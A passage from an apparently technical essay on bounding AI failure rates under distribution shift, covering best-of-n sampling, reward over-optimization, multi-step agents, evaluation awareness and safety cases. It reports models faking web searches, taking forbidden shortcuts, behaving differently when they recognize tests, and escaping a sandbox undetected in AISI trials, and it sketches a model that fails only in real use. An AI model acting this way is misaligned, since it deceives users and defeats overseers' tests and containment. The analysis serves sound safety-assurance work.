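Another approach tries to use only features whose relationship to the label does not change under the shift. Causal reasoning offers a way to choose them. If a set of features Z contains the direct causes of the label, and nothing interferes with how they produce it, the probability of each label given Z stays the same when other parts of the system change. The term D(Q_{Y|Z}‖P_{Y|Z}) in the chain rule for KL divergence is then zero. The vendor still needs a limit on D(Q_Z‖P_Z), but this divergence is never larger than the one between the full inputs.

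The argument depends on the direction of causation. A pathologist labels an image after looking at it, so features of the image can cause the label. If the label is the disease itself, the disease causes the image, and the appearance of each class is more likely to be what stays the same, as label shift assumes.

Yang, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Specify Robust Causal Representation from Mixed Observations*, try to learn causal features without being told which ones they are. Their basic method keeps as much information about the label as possible while discarding other information about the input. Their proof assumes a particular causal graph and an invertible map from the hidden factors to the observed data. They acknowledge that in practice this objective has difficulty separating causes from other correlated features. For example, if a cause matches the label 75% of the time and an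 effect matches it 90%, a method that selects the most informative single feature will choose the effect.

Yang and colleagues therefore add a term that simulates interventions on the learned features. These interventions take place inside the model, so the conclusion still depends on the assumed graph. In their experiments on synthetic and real data, their method was more robust to distribution shifts and adversarial attacks than the methods they compared it with.

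Independent evidence for invariance methods is less encouraging. Invariant risk minimization looks for features that have the same relationship to the label in every training environment. Koh and colleagues tested it on the tumor images of Camelyon17-WILDS and found that, on images from a new hospital, it did no better than ordinary training. With only three training hospitals, a feature can have a stable relationship to the label in all of them by chance and still fail in a fourth.

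More environments make such a coincidence less likely. Suppose a vendor chooses a feature and then finds that its relationship to the label holds at 19 hospitals not used to choose it. If a 20th hospital is exchangeable with these, the probability that the relationship holds at all 19 but fails at the 20th is at most 5%. As with the error rates, this figure comes from the hospitals being exchangeable, not from the causal graph.

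## Applying these guarantees to deployed AI models

A vendor selling to hospitals has to guess how different the next customer will be. The developer of a language model is just as uncertain about new users, but also shifts the distribution on purpose. The developer may have the model write several answers and show only the best one, or train it further to write answers that score well. The developer can often limit the size of these changes before release, but nobody can limit in advance the shifts caused by new users' tasks, attackers' prompts, or changes in people's behavior once they rely on the model.

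A data point is now a prompt x together with the model's output y. P is the distribution in the developer's tests, Q is the distribution in use, and A is the set of prompt–output pairs that count as dangerous failures.

### Choosing the best of several outputs

In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n outputs for the same prompt. A reward model, which is a network trained to predict how good people will find an output, scores each one, and the system returns the highest scorer. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the resulting distribution exactly. Let F(y) be the probability that a single output scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two outputs have the same score, the system returns y when all n outputs score no higher than y but not all of them score lower, so

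Q(y|x) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

The difference F(y) − F⁻(y) is P(y|x). For numbers between 0 and 1 with a ≥ b, aⁿ − bⁿ is at most n(a − b), so no output becomes more than n times as likely. A simpler argument gives the same limit even with ties. The system can return a failure only if at least one of the n outputs is a failure, so if the failure rate under P is p and the prompts stay the same,

Q(A) ≤ 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ np.

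With n = 16, a failure rate of one in a million becomes at most 16 in a million, and a rate of 3% becomes at most 39%. These limits hold even if the reward model scores failures higher than good answers.

Beirami and colleagues also prove that D(Q‖P) is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.84 nats for n = 16. Earlier papers had treated this formula as the exact value. It can be far too high: if the model has only two equally likely outputs, the divergence never exceeds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, however large n is. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) adds limits for the other direction and for Rényi divergence. For a failure with probability one in a million under P, the developer of a best-of-16 system could therefore certify any of the following:

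| Measure | Largest value for n = 16 | Limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio | 16 | 0.0016% |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | 2.11 nats | 0.29% |
| D(Q‖P) | 1.84 nats | 16.5% |
| Total variation | 0.78 | 78% |
| D(P‖Q) | 12.2 nats | more than 99.99% |

All five statements are true of the same system. Someone who reads only the last two would conclude that selection makes the system impossible to certify.

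### Training against a reward

Reinforcement learning changes the model instead of filtering its outputs. A common objective is to maximize

E_Q[r(x,y)] − β D(Q‖P),

where r is the reward model's score and β sets the penalty for moving away from the original model P. As Beirami and colleagues note, the best Q has probabilities proportional to P(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β). This is the exponential tilt that gave the worst case in a KL ball, with the reward in place of the loss. One objection to KL balls was that hospitals do not select patients according to a model's errors. That objection fails here, because if the reward model gives its highest scores to failures, training moves the model toward exactly the distribution that the KL bound guards against.

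Suppose a reward model correctly gives ordinary outputs a reward of 0.5. One output in a million is a failure that should get 0, but the model gives it 1. Its average error under P is then only 0.000001. The next table shows what happens if training reaches the optimum.

| β | Failure rate after training | D(Q‖P) | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.015% | 0.0006 nats | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 2.2% | 0.19 nats | 0.49 |
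| 0.03 | 94.5% | 12.8 nats | 0.03 |

Fluri and colleagues (2024) show in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a reward model's low training error does not ensure low regret after optimization, where regret is the shortfall from the best achievable true reward. The error is an average under P, but optimization shifts the outputs toward those the reward model scores highest, which may be rare under P.

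The middle row also shows why a KL penalty is a weaker safeguard than a cap on n. The row's divergence of 0.19 nats is about a tenth of the limit for best-of-16 sampling, but its failure rate is more than a thousand times higher than best-of-16 would allow. If all scores lie in an interval of length R and training reaches the optimum, a KL penalty does ensure that no output becomes more than exp(R/β) times as likely. Matching the best-of-16 cap of 16 would require β to be at least 0.36R, and at β = 0.1R the cap is about 22,000.

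Real training only approximates the optimum, so the developer has to check the result. This is easier with language models than with hospital images, because the developer can calculate the probability each model assigns to any output. Averaging the log ratio of the two models' probabilities over outputs sampled from the new model estimates D(Q‖P). But this average gives little information about outputs too rare to appear in the sample, and an average over prompts does not limit the failure rate on any single prompt.

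### New users, attackers and the model's own effects

None of these limits covers a change in the prompts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how a new model will behave with real users. They take conversations that users had with an earlier OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then counts how often 20 kinds of misbehavior occur. For three releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate the grader later found in real use.

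The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for a habit of using the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own conversations, which removes any change in the prompts. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. With a perfect simulation, the change in prompts would have caused errors of at most about 2.5-fold.

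That is encouraging evidence about how much ordinary traffic changes between releases, but it concerns a single change of model, and the data exclude business accounts, automated access and conversations with attached files. Williams and colleagues say their forecasts are conditional on the sampled traffic, and warn that new tools, new applications or world events could change the traffic. A simulation of one million conversations would also have less than a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

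Attackers are harder to allow for because the risk they pose depends on how failures are spread across prompts, not only on the average failure rate. Suppose the average is one in a million. If every prompt fails at that rate, an attacker who sends the same prompt 10,000 times has at most a 1% chance of success. But if one prompt in a million fails every time, an attacker who finds it succeeds on the first try. A test on randomly drawn prompts cannot distinguish these cases unless it is large enough to include the bad prompt. Because the attacker chooses Q, data on past users cannot bound how far Q is from P.

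Deploying a model can also change the inputs it receives. Suppose a model errs on 1% of easy tasks and half of hard ones, and 5% of the tasks in its tests are hard. Its test error rate is about 3.5%. If users come to trust the model and give it more hard tasks, so that 30% are hard, its error rate rises to 15.7%. The bounds on the shift gap still hold if Q is the distribution after users have adapted, but nobody can observe that distribution before release. Wu and colleagues' bound on the average model needs a further change because it assumes a deployment point is independent of W, whereas here Q depends on which model the developer released.

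### Small changes over many steps

An agent is a model that acts repeatedly, for instance by running commands and reading the results. Its data point is a whole run. The probability of a run is the probability of its starting situation, multiplied by the probability of each action and of each response from the environment. The same model chooses the actions in testing and in use, so the action probabilities cancel in the density ratio. The chain rule then gives

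D(P‖Q) = D(starting situations) + Σ D(response at step t, given everything before it),

where each term in the sum is an average over runs from P.

If every step adds 0.01 nats of KL divergence, a run of 100 steps adds 1 nat. Pinsker's inequality then limits the total variation to √(0.01/2) = 0.07 for one step and √(1/2) = 0.71 for the whole run. The exact total variation can also grow this much. If each response contains an independent Gaussian signal whose mean has shifted enough to add 0.01 nats, the exact value is 0.52 after 100 steps and 0.97 after 1,000. To keep the Pinsker limit at 0.05 over 100 steps, the developer would have to show that each step adds at most 0.00005 nats.

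Liu's bound uses the largest divergence at each step instead of an average over runs. It therefore does not require knowing which situations the agent will reach, but one unusual situation can determine the bound.

Density ratios also multiply across steps. If no response becomes more than 1.05 times as likely at any step, the cap on the ratio for a 100-step run is 1.05¹⁰⁰ ≈ 131. With best-of-16 sampling at every step, the cap is 16¹⁰⁰, which is useless.

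A guarantee about each step avoids this. Suppose that in every situation the model's chance of taking a dangerous action at the next step is at most 0.0001%. Best-of-16 sampling raises that to at most 0.0016%, so the chance of any dangerous action in 100 such steps is at most 0.16%, whatever path the run takes. Such a guarantee is hard to establish for every situation, because tests establish only an average over the situations they contain. It also doesn't cover harm from a series of individually acceptable actions. OpenAI makes this point about long-running models, recommending that developers judge what a sequence of actions is leading to and that tests match real runs in distribution and length.

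### Models that can recognize a test

A model may be able to detect differences between the developer's tests and real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. If it can tell tests from use with a balanced accuracy of 0.9, the classifier test described earlier puts the total variation at 0.8 or more. With a failure rate of 1% in tests, the upper bound on the failure rate in use is then at least 81%.

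Measured values of total variation are higher still. Williams and colleagues gave records of GPT-5.2's work to separate copies of the same model and asked whether each record came from a test. The copies answered yes for 98.9% to 100% of the records in each of six groups of standard tests, and for 5.38% of the real conversations. The total variation between each group and the real conversations is therefore at least about 0.94. Since the same model produced all the records, the difference must come from the inputs and environments. The copies relied mainly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

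Developers can remove only some of these signs. A test of an untrusted agent has to prevent real harm, so it cannot include every situation in which the agent could cause it. Even a realistic test therefore differs from deployment in the agent's opportunities to cause harm, which is the difference that matters most for safety.

Suppose a model failed exactly when it judged that it was in real use. With GPT-5.2's detection rates, it would fail in at most about 1% of test runs and in about 95% of real conversations. The evidence does not suggest that GPT-5.2 fails in this way, but a total variation bound covers every possible model, so it has to allow for one that does.

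Some published figures need converting before anyone can use them in a bound. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, tested 12 models on 413 records from tests and 333 from real use, and report AUCs from 0.76 to 0.89. An AUC is not an accuracy, but it still implies that

TV ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUC)),

because a detector whose detection rate never exceeds its false-alarm rate by more than TV has an AUC of at most ½ + TV − TV²/2. The reported range therefore corresponds to a total variation of at least 0.31 to 0.53, apart from sampling error.

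That limit applies to the records Li and colleagues collected, which come from public sources and may not resemble any company's traffic. The records also came from different models. In a separate comparison using only records from real use, which model wrote a record explained 11% of the variation in how test-like it appeared. Some of the apparent difference between tests and real use may therefore come from differences between the models.

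Other figures are counts of how often a model mentions that it might be in a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found that in 96% of runs the model considered whether it was being evaluated. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) gives this figure in its account of AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The 96% covers only tests, so it is not a measure of accuracy at telling tests from real conversations. If the model raised the same question in 96% of real conversations, the figure would not be evidence of any difference between the two. The next table compares it with measurements that cover both.

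| Measurement | In tests | In real use | Total variation at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, when asked, calls a standard coding task a test | 100% | 5.38% | 0.95 |
| GPT-5.2 mentions being tested in its reasoning, in tests for scheming | 26.8% | 0.018% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.2, when asked, calls a simulated deployment a test | 5.12% | 5.38% | 0.003 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 considers whether it is being evaluated | 96% | unknown | no conclusion |

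The second row shows how much a count of stated awareness can miss. GPT-5.2 identified 99.99% of the same tests when asked directly. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar mismatch in six open-weight models. A linear detector on each model's internal activations separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUC above 0.7. But at least 93.9% of each model's outputs on an honesty test showed no sign of awareness, and the detector's score for a prompt barely predicted whether the output would show any.

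The third row is encouraging for simulated deployment, but it does not put an upper limit on the total variation, since another detector might do better. Realistic simulation is also harder for agents. Williams and colleagues gave a detector pairs of runs, one real and one with simulated tool responses. With a basic simulator, the detector mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator also had the original run, the matching code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the detector made this mistake 49.5% of the time, close to the rate expected from guessing.

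### Recognizing a test does not mean failing in use

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially, and a false description moved them in the opposite direction from a true one. A model's behavior may therefore depend more on what it believes a test is for than on whether it recognizes the test.

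A newer model gave a different result in a small experiment. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested models on a task that tempts them to take a forbidden shortcut. Some runs opened with a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. Adding this line reduced the share of runs with a shortcut from 57% to 53% for Claude Fable 5.1, and from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2. peralice calls the results very tentative, and these figures come from a single task.

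The experiment illustrates why total variation is the wrong tool here. The two versions of the task can always be told apart by their opening line, so the total variation between them is 1 for both models, yet one model's behavior changed by 4 percentage points and the other's by 27. A guarantee requires a limit on how much the model's behavior depends on signs that it is being tested. Comparing P with Q cannot establish that limit, because it is a property of the model. Experiments that add or remove those signs provide some evidence for it, but only for the signs that the experimenters thought to change.

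### What a certificate adds to a safety argument

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Supporters of formal guarantees want such arguments to rest on explicit assumptions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes guarantees of this kind, which hold relative to a stated model of the world. When assumptions are explicit, developers can see what they need to control, and others can see what to dispute. The breakdown radius is useful for the same reason, because it converts an acceptable failure rate into a specific claim about the size of the shift.

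Critics reply that these guarantees depend entirely on their assumptions. Suppose a developer establishes a failure rate of at most one in a million under P, which takes about 3 million trials without a failure. The system uses best-of-16 sampling, and the developer assumes that no kind of prompt will be more than c times as common in use as in the tests. The failure rate in use is then at most 16c in a million, which is 0.016% if c is 10 and 1.6% if c is 1,000. The developer can support the one in a million with the trials and the factor of 16 with the sampler's design, but has no measurement to support the value of c.

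More testing does not solve this problem. If the statistical part of the argument holds with 95% confidence and there is a 10% chance that the assumption about c is false, the certificate supports about 85% confidence in its conclusion. Raising the statistical confidence to 99.9% through more testing would increase this only to about 90%.

Evaluation awareness strengthens the critics' case. Li and colleagues argue that any safety case built on a recognizable benchmark must account for the possibility that the model would behave differently in use. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often said it was being tested.

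Both sides can accept the mathematics, but a certificate is useful only if someone can enforce or check its assumption. A developer can enforce a cap on n, on the number of steps or on the list of available tools. A claim about next year's ordinary users is weaker, but past releases provide evidence for it. Williams and colleagues recommend publishing forecasts before a release and checking them afterward. A certificate based on randomly drawn prompts offers almost no assurance against attackers, so the safety case against them has to rely on other defenses.

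### Judging a certificate

A certificate is valid only for the system and conditions it names. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, an environment meant to confine an agent, 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, according to 凤凰网科技. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version without its safeguards, so neither the 45% nor the 16% describes the released model.

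The certificate should also specify in advance which events would make it invalid. Changes to the model, its tools, the length of its runs or the number of outputs it chooses from are easy to detect because the developer controls them. Detecting changes in how people use the model requires monitoring. If the certified failure rate is at most 16 in a million and failures are independent, the probability of 24 or more failures in a million conversations is below 4%. The developer could agree to retest if the count reaches 24, or a lower number if monitors catch only half of all failures. Incidents can also trigger a retest. For example, OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model after several incidents and turned the failures it had observed into new tests.

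| What to check | An answer that others can examine | An answer that leaves the guarantee empty |
|---|---|---|
| Which distribution did the tests use? | Named traffic, dates, tools, run length and model version, with all exclusions listed | "Typical use" |
| Which divergence limits the shift, and in which direction? | A density ratio q/p of at most 16, for the same prompts | "A small KL divergence" |
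| Where does the radius come from? | A limit built into the system, or a record of comparable releases | A value chosen because it makes the bound pass |
| Does the guarantee cover an average or one model? | The released model, at a stated confidence level | An average over training runs, presented as a fact about the released model |
| What triggers retesting? | A list of changes, a failure count and a named person who must act | "Periodic review" |
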